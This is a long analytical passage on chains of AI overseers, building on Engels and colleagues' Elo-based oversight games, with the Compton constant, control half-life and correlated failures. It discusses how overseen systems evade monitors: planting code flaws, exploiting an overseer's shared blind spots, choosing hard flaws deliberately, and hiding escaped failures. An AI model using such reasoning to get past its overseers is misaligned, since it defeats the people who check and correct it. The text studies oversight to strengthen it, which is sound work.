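$D$ only multiplies the rest of this expression, so apart from rounding, the best step size depends on the advantage alone. The next table lists the best step size for several advantages and the results for a total gap of 1,000 points.

| Overseer's advantage | Ideal step | Best number of steps for a gap of 1,000 | Success with one step | Success with the best number |
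|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The whole gap | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 363 | 3 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 262 | 4 | 1.0% | 3.4% |
| 400 | 198 | 5 | 3.1% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 174 | 6 | 50% | 95% |

With an advantage of 100 or 200 points, the ideal step is larger than the advantage, so the overseer is more likely to lose each step than win it. Smaller steps would improve its odds in each one, but not by enough to make up for the extra contests it would have to win.

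The table also suggests that developers should put more effort into raising the advantage than into choosing the number of steps. Over a gap of 1,000 points, raising the advantage from 200 to 400 makes the best chain about seven times as likely to succeed. With the advantage fixed at 200, using the best number of steps instead of one makes success about three times as likely.

If the advantage stays the same, doubling the distance $D$ squares the probability of success, because the logarithm of that probability is proportional to $D$. A chain that succeeds 90% of the time over some distance would succeed 81% of the time over twice that distance and 66% over four times that distance, even if its developers chose the best number of steps each time.

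### Why a larger gap can make oversight easier

Engels and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict this. If $d$ stays fixed while $D$ grows, a chain becomes more likely to succeed. With $d = 300$, the best chain succeeds 18.4% of the time when $D = 500$, and a six-step chain succeeds 76% of the time when $D = 1{,}000$. A single step succeeds 15.1% of the time in both cases, because its success rate depends only on $d$.

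This is because fixing $d$ fixes how good the final system is at the game. If $D$ is larger, the final system has the same skill at the game but is much further above the first overseer in general capability. The systems between them are then worse at evading oversight, because the overseen systems' line slopes down from the final system over a longer distance. The first overseer therefore faces a weaker opponent, and each later overseer gains more from its promotions. In the formula, the advantage $D - d$ has risen from 200 points to 700.

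This does not mean that more capable systems are easier to oversee. Changing $D$ but not $d$ means choosing a different game, in which a given level of general capability is less useful for evasion. In the same game, a system 500 points more capable would also have a higher game rating. With slopes of 1, $d$ would rise from 300 to 800, the advantage would stay at 200, and the best chain would succeed only 3.4% of the time.

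### Unequal slopes

If the two slopes are equal but not 1, the same formulas hold with $D$ multiplied by the slope. For example, in an easy game with slopes of 0.5, the ideal step would still be 174 points of game Elo, which is 347 points of general Elo. Chains work less well in such games because even a large difference in general capability changes the odds only slightly.

If the slopes are unequal, the overseer's advantage changes along the chain, from $m_H D - d$ at the first overseer's level of capability to $m_G D - d$ at the final system's level. The first step is the hardest if the line for overseers is steeper, and the last step is the hardest if the line for overseen systems is steeper.

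In one case that Engels and colleagues illustrate, $m_G = 1$, $m_H = 2$, $D = 1{,}000$ and $d = 1{,}200$. The overseer starts with an advantage of 800 points but has a disadvantage of 200 at the final system's level. The best chain has four steps, with success rates of 85%, 57%, 24% and 7%. All four steps succeed 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single-step chain. Swapping the two slopes while keeping $D$ and $d$ would reverse the order of the four rates without changing the chain's overall chance of success.

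What decides whether a chain can help is the average of the two slopes. In their numerical results, Engels and colleagues find that one step is always best when $d$ is at least as large as $D$ times this average. The argument for equal slopes extends to this case. If $q_1, \dots, q_n$ are the odds against the overseer in the individual steps, then

$$(1+q_1)(1+q_2)\cdots(1+q_n) > 1 + q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n$$

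Adding up the rating differences in the steps gives

$$q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n = 10^{\,\left[d + (n-1)\left(d - \frac{m_G + m_H}{2}D\right)\right]/400}$$

When $d$ is at least $D$ times the average slope, this product is at least $10^{d/400}$, which is the odds against a single step succeeding, so the chain again does worse. The quantity in the inner bracket is the negative of the overseer's average advantage over the whole range. An overseer with an advantage on average can therefore benefit from a chain even if it has none over part of the range.

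Slopes matter most when the gap is large. Suppose the overseer starts with an advantage of 200 points and the gap is 1,000. With both slopes at 1, the best chain has four steps and succeeds 3.4% of the time. Raising only the overseers' slope to 1.5 increases the best success rate to 19%, with six steps. Raising only the overseen systems' slope to 1.5 reduces it to 0.06%, with a single step.

In that last game, a chain would be worthwhile over some shorter gaps because the overseer starts with an advantage. But the advantage shrinks by half a point for every point of capability. Once the gap reaches 800 points, the average advantage is zero, and adding steps no longer improves on a single step. Backdoor Code had slopes in this order, with models improving faster at planting flaws than at finding them.

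### The flat parts of the curves

The chain formula uses only the rising part of the double ReLU curve, although the curve also has a flat part at each end. Engels and colleagues justify this by considering where the first overseer and the final system might be:

- If the first overseer is on its upper flat part, a more capable overseer would be no better at the game. The last step of any chain would be as hard as going straight to the final system, and the earlier steps would only add risk. One step is best.
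- If the first overseer is on its lower flat part, it plays exactly as well as an overseer at the point where the curve starts to rise. The calculation can start from that point.
- If the final system is on its upper flat part, it plays exactly as well as a less capable system at the point where the curve levels off. The calculation can end at that point, with the last overseer facing the real final system instead.
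- If the final system is on its lower flat part, every weaker system is just as hard to oversee. The first step of any chain would be as hard as the single step, so one step is best.

A levelling off in evasion can therefore help the overseer a great deal. If evasion stopped improving at some level of capability, a chain that reached that level could oversee any stronger system at no extra risk.

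However, these four cases consider only the two ends of the chain. The overseers' curve could level off partway along while the overseen systems' curve kept rising. The first overseer and the final system would both be on the rising parts of their curves, but the later overseers would have lower ratings than the straight line predicts. Once an overseer reached its ceiling, further promotions would be useless, and the best plan would be to cover the remaining distance in one large step. In this situation, the formula would overestimate the chance of success and could recommend too many steps.

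### What equal spacing leaves out

Engels and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound because a more complicated arrangement of steps might do better than an evenly spaced one. When the slopes are equal, however, no arrangement does better than even spacing. Each additional point of distance reduces the overseer's chances by a larger proportion in a large step than in a small one, so moving distance from a larger step to a smaller one improves the chain's chance of success until the two steps are the same size.

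With unequal slopes, uneven spacing can help, but perhaps not by much. In the example above, with an overseers' slope of 1.5, an initial advantage of 200 points and a gap of 1,000, the best evenly spaced chain succeeds 19.1% of the time. Optimising the size of every step raises this to 19.2%.

The bigger difficulty is that developers may not have evenly spaced systems. In the first worked case, an intermediate system halfway up the 500-point gap gives an 18.4% chance of success. If the only available system is 100 points above the first overseer, the second step has to cover 400 points and the chance falls to 15.4%, barely better than the 15.1% with no intermediate system.

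Current models' scores are far from evenly spaced. Among the models that Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lists as top performers for their cost, four score between 1493 and 1506, while a 93-point gap separates GLM-5.3 Flash at 1475 from Qwen3 30B at 1382. For a very easy game with slopes of 1, the formula gives a step of 174 points, which is more than the 164 points between Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 1506, and Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, at 1342. Under the formula, a model of roughly Gemma's level would therefore oversee Fable directly in such a game.

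Plans for automating alignment research usually treat each generation of models as one step, however large that step is. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes such a plan. Copies of one agent work with human researchers to estimate the probability that the next agent is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy the new agent, which then helps assess its own successor. The hope is that the gap between generations stays small enough for each agent to do the research needed for its successor.

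In a plan like this, the pace of training sets the number of steps. Developers could skip generations that were too close together and train an extra model to fill a large gap. But under the formula, a small gap does not by itself make the chain more likely to succeed. In a game where the overseer has only a modest advantage, a long series of small improvements, each with its own inspection, could be much less likely to succeed than a few larger ones.

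## The 2025 estimates and what they mean

Engels and colleagues estimated how well chains would do in the four games by putting each game's fitted lines into the chain formula. They assumed that every overseer and overseen system lies exactly on its line, and that neither line levels off. The table gives their estimates for a 400-point gap in general Elo, using the best number of steps for each game.

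| Game | Best chain's chance of success at 400 points | Best number of steps as the gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | Increases |
| Debate | 51.7% | Increases |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | One, then two, then one again |
| Wargames | 9.4% | Increases |

These figures are for the best number of steps, so a single step would do no better. The chance of success generally falls as the gap grows. Engels and colleagues write in their online summary that it quickly approaches zero beyond about 1,000 points, but Debate must be an exception, because they describe its curve in the paper as settling near 50%.

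In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the overseers' steeper slope gives later overseers a growing advantage, and a longer chain makes more use of it.

### Why Backdoor Code returns to one step

In Backdoor Code, where overseen systems improve faster than overseers, Engels and colleagues found that two steps are best when the capability gap between them is in a middle range, the "Goldilocks zone".

In an invented example of how this can happen, the overseers' slope is 1, the overseen systems' slope is 1.5, and the first overseer has a 250-point advantage at equal capability.

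| Total gap | Success with one step | Success with two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | **42.9%** | 36.6% |
| 400 | 11.8% | **12.7%** |
| 600 | 2.3% | **2.8%** |
| 800 | 0.42% | **0.48%** |
| 1,000 | **0.075%** | 0.070% |

Two steps are best for gaps between about 340 and 940 points. Below that range, a single step is still fairly easy, and having to win twice lowers the chance of success more than the smaller steps raise it.

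Above that range, splitting the gap no longer makes the task easier. When an overseer is far behind, each additional 400 points of deficit cuts its chance of winning by roughly a factor of ten, so multiplying the chances of two steps is much like adding their deficits. With a gap of 600 points, the deficits in the two steps add up to 550 points, compared with 650 for a single step. With a gap of 1,000 points, they add up to 1,250, the same as for a single step.

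Engels and colleagues say one step becomes best again because, at high levels of capability, overseers have lower ratings than the systems they oversee. In this example, the overseers lose their advantage 500 points above the first overseer, but two steps remain best for much larger gaps because the average advantage over the whole gap is still positive. But the second step never helps much. At 400 points, it raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

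### How the estimates compare with guessing

A judge that picks a side at random is right 50% of the time, so Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than chance, though it is much higher than the other estimates. It corresponds to an Elo lead of only 12 points. The 20 questions behind the main results are far too few to detect a difference of 1.7 percentage points. Success also means less in Debate than in the other games, because the judge only has to pick the right answer to one question.

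A judge that guessed at each step would get through two steps 25% of the time and three steps 12.5%, so an estimate near 50% makes most sense for a single step. The formula also supports this reading, since one step is always best when stronger debaters are no harder to judge. The best number of steps in Debate would increase only if the debaters' line rose at least slightly.

The Mafia estimate is well below the 47% that villagers would achieve in a single step by voting at random, and below the 22% they would achieve in a chain of two. An overseer that knew the discussion was misleading could ignore it and vote at random. The Elo formula doesn't account for this option, so the villagers' predicted chance of success falls towards zero as the Elo gap grows.

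### Extending the lines beyond the data

The 14 models spanned 274 points, so a chain covering 400 points would have to include systems outside that range. If the first overseer were the weakest model in the study, at 1103, the final system would be at 1503, which is 126 points above the strongest model.

Three of the four estimates are lower than any win rate overseers had in the games. Overseers' lowest win rates were roughly 20% in Mafia and Wargames, where the estimates are 13.5% and 9.4%. The difference is largest in Backdoor Code, where the strongest models beat the weakest overseers only about half the time, but the overseer's estimated chance of success is 10.0%.

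Models playing Backdoor Code often failed to write a working flaw even with five attempts. Once they stop failing, the overseen systems' line should flatten, and the 10.0% estimate would be too low. But the overseers' line could flatten too, which would make the estimate too high.

Sampling error is a smaller problem, at least in Wargames. The group ran 50 games for each pairing of 13 models, or 8,450 games in all if every model also faced itself. This should be enough to estimate the ratings fairly well within the tested range, but it gives little evidence about the shape of the lines outside it.

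Small errors in the slopes also matter more over larger gaps. In a single step, a 10% chance of success corresponds to a deficit of 382 points. If the true slope for overseen systems were 0.2 higher or lower, the deficit would grow or shrink by 80 points over a gap of 400, and the chance of success would be 6.5% or 15%. The estimates for Mafia, Backdoor Code and Wargames all fall within that range, so their order is not reliable.

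### What 400 points separates today

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on November 22, with a score of 1527. Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM, scored 1305, 222 points lower. The strongest model in the 2025 study, a version of GPT-4o, now ranks about 100th out of 427 models, and the weakest, Llama 3.2 3B, ranks 380th.

A score 400 points below the top would be 1127. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes keeping scores comparable over time by fixing the score of one model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1114. If Arena still uses this anchor, Gemini 4 Carbon is 413 points above Mixtral, an open model from late 2023, and slightly further above Llama 3.2 3B. So 400 points is roughly the gap between the weakest overseer in the study and the best-rated chatbot today. People comparing answers from two models this far apart would prefer the stronger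 model's about ten times out of eleven.

This comparison is only approximate because Arena has changed how it calculates scores. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several changes since the study:

- In July 2025, Arena began removing more of the repeated prompts, which cut about 10% of votes. It also changed how much weight each vote gets, so that models with many votes no longer dominate.
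- In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently.
- In May 2026, it started counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons, and corrected for two biases in them.

The default scores now also include style control, according to *Chatbot Arena*, LLM Reference's page on the leaderboard. Style control estimates how much features such as an answer's length and number of headings affect people's votes, and separates that effect from the model's score (LMSYS, 2024).

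An anchor keeps one model's score fixed, but changes like these can still move the other models closer together or further apart. Among the models in the study, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than both Llama 3 8B and Gemini Pro in early 2025 but now ranks below them. Repeating the study with the same games and today's scores would therefore give somewhat different slopes.

The scores may also have become a poorer measure of general capability. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, scores 1502, one point lower than Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard in February. People's preferences in everyday chat probably no longer reflect improvements in general capability, since nine months of development are unlikely to have produced none. If so, two models with the same Arena score could differ greatly in their ability to evade oversight, and the formula would treat the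 gap between them as zero.

### If most systems do not try to escape

Every overseen system in the four games played the role of an adversary, so the estimates are the chance of success if every system in the chain tries to evade oversight. Developers hope that most of their systems won't do this.

Let $s$ be the probability that a system tries to evade oversight and $p$ the overseer's chance of stopping it if it does. The step fails only if the system tries and the overseer doesn't stop it, so the probability of success is

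$$1 - s(1 - p)$$

If $s$ is 10% and $p$ is 50%, each step succeeds 95% of the time. Five independent steps then succeed 77% of the time, compared with 3% if every system tries to escape.

The best number of steps can change too. In the earlier example, with a gap of 500 points and an advantage of 200, two steps succeeded more often than one (18.4% against 15.1%). If each system has only a 10% chance of trying to escape, one step does better, succeeding 91.5% of the time against 88.9% for two. A second step means relying on another system that might be dishonest, and that risk now outweighs the better odds in each step.

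The right value of $s$ is hard to know. In October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses real sessions with AI agents to measure problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished a task. This comes closer to measuring what models do without being told to misbehave. However, it would miss a system that hid its behaviour well, and such systems matter most for a chain.

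The estimates also leave out false alarms. In Backdoor Code, the overseer only inspects programs that contain a flaw, so an overseer that flagged every program would win every game. In a real chain, it would also reject every honest system. Suppose 10 of 100 systems are dishonest, and an overseer flags half of these and 20% of the honest ones. It would flag 23 systems, only five of them dishonest, and developers would need another way to tell them apart.

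A real step might also involve many attempts to evade oversight. An overseer that catches only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of catching at least one of 20, if each detection is independent of the others. Catching one would be enough if developers could then withdraw the system before it did lasting harm. But if a single undetected attempt were enough for the system to escape, repeated attempts would help the system.

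### Aviation and nuclear safety limits

Engels and colleagues wanted to put numbers on oversight partly because other dangerous technologies have numerical safety limits. They cite US limits of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors.

These limits are rates over time, while the estimates are probabilities for a single chain, so comparing them requires assuming how often developers would run a chain. If they ran one a year, the 90% chance of failure in Backdoor Code would be 9,000 times the nuclear limit. Even Debate's 48.3% would be more than 4,800 times as high.

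Meeting the nuclear limit with one chain a year would require a 99.99% chance of success. An overseer would need a lead of 1,600 points to reach that in a single step. For a gap of 1,000 points with slopes of 1, the best chain would need an advantage of about 2,080 points at equal capability, more than twice the advantage that gave a 95% chance over the same gap.

Developers could also meet the limit by making systems less likely to attempt an escape. If only one system in 10,000 tried, a single step would meet the limit even if oversight always failed. But developers would need very strong evidence to believe a figure that low, and a few thousand games could not provide it.

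The nuclear limit may also be too lenient for AI. A reactor core can be damaged without anyone dying, whereas losing control of a superhuman system could be permanent.

### The Compton constant

Engels and colleagues propose the name "Compton constant" for the probability that people lose control of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. The name comes from an apocryphal story about the physicist Arthur Compton. He supposedly supported the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945 because he and his colleagues had put the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere at less than 3 in 100,000.

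The group's paper says that the framework's win probability would estimate the Compton constant. However, the formula gives the overseer's probability of winning, so the constant must be one minus that figure. At a gap of 400 points, the constant would be 86.5% for Mafia, 48.3% for Debate, 90.0% for Backdoor Code and 90.6% for Wargames.

Engels and colleagues do not offer these figures as forecasts. They say a useful estimate would need more realistic games, such as ones based on the methods developers use to train models or to limit the harm an untrusted model can do. They argue that such an estimate would be valuable because experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. In their account, Yann LeCun considers the risk negligible, Dario Amodei puts it at 10% to 20%, and Alan Turing and Geoffrey Hinton treated loss of control as the default outcome.

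The constant combines the risk that a system tries to escape with the risk that oversight fails to stop it. It would be 10% if every system tried to escape and oversight stopped 90% of them, but also if only 10% tried and oversight stopped none. Developers would need better oversight in the first case and better training in the second. The games measure only how well oversight works, so even if they were realistic, calculating the constant would require a separate estimate of how often systems try to escape.

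### The control half-life

The Compton constant covers one use of a chain, but developers would probably need to oversee new systems repeatedly. If each chain has the same probability $p_c$ of failing, any failure is permanent, and developers run a chain at regular intervals of length $\tau$, the probability of still having control after time $t$ is

$$P(t) = (1 - p_c)^{t/\tau}$$

Engels and colleagues define the control half-life as the time at which this probability reaches 50%:

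$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p_c)}\,\tau$$

For example, if each chain has a 10% chance of failure, the probability of still having control is 90% after one chain, 81% after two and 48% after seven. The half-life is therefore between six and seven intervals. When $p_c$ is small, the half-life is roughly $0.69/p_c$ intervals.

The interval could be short. Arena added five new versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus to its leaderboards between February and September 2026, or about one every two months. The table compares this pace with one chain a year.

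| Chance that each chain fails | Intervals until half-life | Half-life with one chain a year | Half-life with one chain every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 year | 2 months |
| 10% | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 13 months |
| 1% | 69 | 69 years | 11.5 years |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 6,900 years | 1,200 years |

Engels and colleagues suggest that good policy could reduce how often society takes this risk. Running chains half as often would double the half-life. For small risks, halving the chance of failure would have about the same effect.

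The formula assumes that the chance of failure never changes. If systems became harder to oversee over time, people would probably lose control sooner than the half-life suggests. If oversight improved quickly enough, there might be no half-life. For example, if the first chain had a 10% chance of failing and each later chain had half the risk of the one before, the probability of keeping control would never fall below about 81%.

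## What multiplying the steps assumes: theory of dependent failures

The chance that a chain succeeds is always a product, but the numbers to multiply are conditional success rates. If $S_j$ stands for the success of step $j$, then

$$P(S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_n) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(S_n \mid S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_{n-1})$$

The vertical bar means "given that", so $P(S_2 \mid S_1)$ is how often the second step succeeds in chains where the first step did. This rule holds no matter how the steps affect one another.

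Engels and colleagues multiply success rates from separate games, which gives the right answer if success in earlier steps doesn't change the success rates of later ones. They warn that dependencies between real steps "could compound or attenuate errors", but they did not test this because no game in the study depended on the result of another.

The games match the rule in one way, because a conditional rate covers only chains whose overseer is still trustworthy, and every overseer in the games was prompted to be loyal. But success in an earlier step can also be evidence of a system's skill. Suppose half the candidates for B are skilful at the oversight game in both roles and half are clumsy. A defeats 60% of the skilful ones and 90% of the clumsy ones. As overseers of C, the skilful ones win 90% of the time and the clumsy ones 60%. Each step succeeds 75% of the time on average, and multiplying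 gives 56%. The chain actually succeeds 54% of the time, because A more often defeats candidates that make poor overseers.

### Required steps and redundant reviewers

Dependence can help or hurt, depending on whether every part has to work, as in a chain, or only one does, as in a team of reviewers looking for a flaw in the same program.

Suppose developers run 100 three-step chains, and each step fails in 20 of them. If all the failures occur in the same 20 chains, the other 80 succeed. If no two failures occur in the same chain, 60 chains fail and 40 succeed. Any other pattern gives between 40 and 80 successes. Similarly, three reviewers who each miss 20 of the same 100 flaws might all miss the same 20, or they might together catch all 100.

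| How the failures fall | Three required steps, each 80% reliable: all succeed | Three reviewers, each missing 20%: all miss |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 80% | 20% |
| Independently | 51.2% | 0.8% |
| Never two together | 40% | 0% |

For two events with the same success rate $p$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the formulas are

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{both fail}) = (1-p)^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

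Correlation raises the chance that two steps both succeed and the chance that they both fail by the same amount. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ = 80% and the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the increase is eight percentage points. A two-step chain then succeeds 72% of the time instead of 64%, a modest gain, but two reviewers who each catch a flaw 80% of the time both miss it 12% of the time instead of 4%, three times as often.

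How far the product can be from the chain's true success rate depends on how reliable the steps are. In the earlier case with a 1,000-point advantage, each of the five steps succeeded 99.2% of the time, and multiplying gave 96.1%. With those rates, the true figure must lie between about 96.1% and 99.2% however the steps depend on each other, so multiplying is almost the most pessimistic assumption. In the case with a 200-point advantage, multiplying two steps of 42.9% gave 18.4%, but the true figure could be anything from zero to 42.9%. The estimates from the four games are less reliable in the same way.

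These ranges take each step's average success rate as given. If developers discover a new flaw that threatens every step, the chain is less safe than they thought, even though the flaw makes the failures more correlated.

### Overseers that resemble the systems they oversee

Dependence can arise between an overseer and the system it oversees, among several overseers at one step, or between successive steps. When an overseer resembles the system it oversees, the success rate of that one step changes. If both learned from the same training data that an unsafe way of handling passwords is fine, the system will write it and the overseer will approve it, even if both are honest.

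Elo ratings would barely show whether a model is unusually bad at catching its own copies, because each model has a single rating in each role and only 14 of the 196 pairings matched a model with itself. In a real chain, developers would probably use successive generations of their own models, so the models in every pairing would be closely related.

Suppose an overseer would win 90% of the time against an unrelated system of the same skill, but it and its actual opponent share a blind spot that covers a fifth of possible flaws. The overseer then wins 72% of the time. Over three such steps, the chain's chance of success falls from 73% to 37%.

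An adversary could make this worse by using only the flaws its overseer cannot see. A system with exactly the same blind spot might not know about it, so it would make mistakes there but not exploit it on purpose. A stronger system may have outgrown the blind spot and know that its predecessor has not.

### Several overseers at one step

Adding overseers to a step to raise its success rate resembles an approach engineers have tried with safety software, in which separate teams write two programs for the same job. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) reviews careful experiments showing that separately written programs do not fail independently. If each program fails once in 1,000 emergencies, both will generally fail together more often than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent.

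Programs written by separate teams can fail together because some situations are harder than others. When one program fails, the situation is more likely to be a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too, even if the teams never met or copied from each other.

The effect can be large. Let $\theta$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a particular flaw, which varies from flaw to flaw. Even if two reviewers judge each flaw independently, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is

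$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where $E$ denotes an average over flaws. The variance is the penalty for uneven difficulty. Suppose 80% of flaws are easy and reviewers miss 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and reviewers miss 80% of them. Each reviewer still misses 20% overall. But two reviewers both miss 13% of flaws, compared with 4% if difficulty did not vary, and three reviewers all miss 10%, compared with 0.8%. Ten reviewers would still miss 2%.

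The same spread of difficulty helps a chain. Suppose 80% of chains face easy conditions, with a 5% risk of failure at each step, and 20% face hard conditions, with an 80% risk at each step. A three-step chain then succeeds 69% of the time. If every step instead carried the average risk of 20%, it would succeed 51% of the time.

However, the situations a safety program faces are not chosen to make it fail, whereas a system that wants to evade oversight can choose a hard flaw every time. Three reviewers would then all miss the flaw 51% of the time, and the developers could learn little about how safe they were from the reviewers' average record on ordinary flaws.

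Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* describes how engineers sometimes informally assume that each of two programs is somewhat worse than the evidence suggests, multiply the two failure rates, and hope that this caution covers any dependence. The paper instead bases a bound on how confident an assessor is that the failures are "not worse than independence". Suppose each program fails once in 1,000 emergencies, and the assessor is 90% confident that their failures meet this condition. The bound allows for a 10% chance that the two programs always fail together, so it is about one failure in 10,000 emergencies. This is 100 times the rate that simple multiplication gives, and nearly all of it comes from the assessor's doubt.

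Littlewood and Rushby found a way to make multiplication valid again. They had in mind reactors like Sizewell B in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut the reactor down. The main system ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults at all. They therefore asked how likely the backup was to have any design faults, rather than how often it would fail.

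Let $p_A$ be the chance that the complex system fails in a random emergency and $p_B$ the chance that the simple one is imperfect. Both systems can fail only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple system is perfect was fixed when it was built, so it does not depend on which emergency occurs. The chance of both failing is therefore at most $p_A \times p_B$, even if an imperfect simple system fails every time it is needed. With a $p_A$ of one in 1,000 and a $p_B$ of one in 100, this limit is one in 100,000. Both numbers are uncertain, and whatever makes an assessor too optimistic about one may also make them too optimistic about the other.

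This suggests pairing a capable AI overseer with a very simple check, such as a network block that stops a system from sending anything out, rather than with a second AI overseer. An adversary that knew the AI overseer's weaknesses could raise $p_A$ to 1, but the bound would still be $p_B$. However, simple checks cover only what engineers can specify exactly. A network block cannot be used to judge whether a research report is honest, and AI overseers are used because such judgements are needed.

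### Failures that alignment methods share

Developers could also use several different methods at each step, rather than several overseers using the same one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how much protection this would give. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent but 10% when the methods always fail together.

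Dung and Mai checked seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems, and tasks that are as hard to evaluate as to perform. Three inexpensive methods turned out to be nearly interchangeable:

- Training on human feedback is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions.
- Training on feedback from another AI is vulnerable to the same five and to collusion.
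- Weak-to-strong training, in which a stronger model learns from labels produced by a weaker one, is vulnerable to the same six as AI feedback.

Using all three at once would add little protection against those conditions. Debate combined better with representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only weakness these two definitely share is that a model may behave well in training but apply the wrong lesson in new situations.

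Dung and Mai's analysis rests on judgement, and they call it exploratory. It identifies conditions that could defeat each method but doesn't estimate how likely those conditions are, so two methods with the same weaknesses might still fail at different times. Their table lists iterated amplification as immune to deception and collusion, but they write in the text that AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both.

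A sudden jump in capability matters especially for a chain because it could make feedback from a weaker AI, weak-to-strong training and possibly debate all fail at the same step. A developer who used all three would then lose most of the redundancy at the step where the next system was furthest ahead of its overseer.

### How dependence between steps changes the best number

The formula for the optimal number of steps assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, so dependence between successive steps can change that number. The next table compares independent steps with two invented forms of dependence, using the earlier case of a 500-point gap and a 200-point advantage.

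| Steps | Independent steps | A common cause accounts for 20 points of each step's failure rate | Each promotion costs later overseers 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1% | 15.1% | **15.1%** |
| 2 | **18.4%** | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| 3 | 16.4% | 25.7% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 13.5% | **26.4%** | 2.0% |
| 5 | 10.7% | 26.2% | 0.4% |

A common cause is one underlying flaw that makes several steps fail together. All the overseers might, for instance, rely on reading a model's written reasoning, and models might have learned to leave out anything incriminating. In the table, such a flaw exists with probability $c$ = 20%, and if it exists, every step fails. The success rate $p$ measured in single games already includes these failures. For the average to come out right, each step must succeed with probability $p/(1-c)$ when the flaw is absent, so the chain's chance of success is

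$$(1-c)\left(\frac{p}{1-c}\right)^n$$

With two steps, $p$ is 42.9% overall and 53.6% when the flaw is absent. Squaring 53.6% and multiplying by the 80% chance that the flaw is absent gives a 23.0% chance that both steps succeed. Longer chains gain more, because the 20% risk of the flaw applies only once, whereas multiplying $p$ across steps counts it at every step. The best number of steps rises from two to four.

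If all failures had the same cause, a chain of equal steps would be as reliable as any one of them, and developers should make the steps as small as possible. In this example, the chance of success would approach 76%. A chain would also no longer need the overseer to have an advantage. In the earlier example with a 400-point gap and no advantage, one step succeeded 9% of the time and two independent steps succeeded 6% of the time. Two steps do better than one when the correlation between them exceeds about 0.18.

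This is good news only if the win rates measured in the games already reflect the common cause. They would reflect a weakness in how language models read code, but not a difference between models that play a deceptive role because of a prompt and models that deceive in pursuit of their own goals. A 20% common risk left out of the win rates would multiply every figure in the column for independent steps by 0.8. Two steps would still be best, but they would succeed only 14.7% of the time. All four games used prompted adversaries, so the win rates probably leave out at least part of the common risk.

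Nobody knows how large the hidden risk is, and experts disagree about the broader question of how hard it is to align superhuman AI. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records an August 2026 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI laboratories' safety plans, and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution. Yudkowsky expected the problem to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. In the common-cause model, Yudkowsky's position would correspond to $c$ close to 1, and the number of steps would then hardly matter.

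The last column of the table instead shows a flaw that builds up. Suppose A slightly overrates confident explanations. When it corrects B, it rewards confidence, which makes B a slightly worse judge than its general capability suggests. B then passes on this weakness and adds one of its own. If each promotion lowers the game Elo of later overseers by 100 points, the second overseer is 100 points worse than expected, the third 200 points worse, and so on. A single step is then best. In the easier case with a 1,000-point advantage, the best number of steps falls from five to two or three, and the chain's chance of success falls from 96.1% to 91.8%.

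Errors could also shrink if developers found and repaired some failures in time. If they repaired half, a step that succeeded 80% of the time would in effect succeed 90% of the time, and three steps would all succeed 73% of the time instead of 51%. But a system that has slipped past its overseer has a reason to hide the failure, and it carries out the next inspection. Developers would therefore need evidence from outside the chain, such as from people rechecking a sample of the work.

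### What passing an inspection proves

The chain formula treats a system as trustworthy once its overseer has won. In Backdoor Code, however, the overseer wins if it catches a model that has planted a flaw, or if the model fails to plant one that works. Neither result gives much reason to promote the model to overseer. Engels and colleagues describe the trusted systems as aligning the untrusted ones, so the model must be changed before it is promoted, presumably by retraining, and the formula assumes that this always works.

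As before, let $s$ be the probability that a system tries to evade oversight and $p$ the probability that the overseer catches it. Let $f$ be the probability that retraining then makes the system honest, rather than more careful. The chance of a trustworthy system at the end of the step is

$$1 - s(1 - pf)$$

If every system tries to evade oversight, a 50% chance of catching it and a 50% chance of fixing it give a 25% chance of success, half the chance given by the game alone. If only 10% of systems try, each step succeeds 92.5% of the time, and five steps succeed 68% of the time instead of the 77% calculated earlier.

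Repeated inspections can make this worse. If developers retrain a system each time it fails and test it again with the same overseer, a dishonest system needs to pass only once. One that has a 50% chance of escaping notice each time has a 97% chance of passing within five attempts. Developers might mistake that pass for successful retraining.

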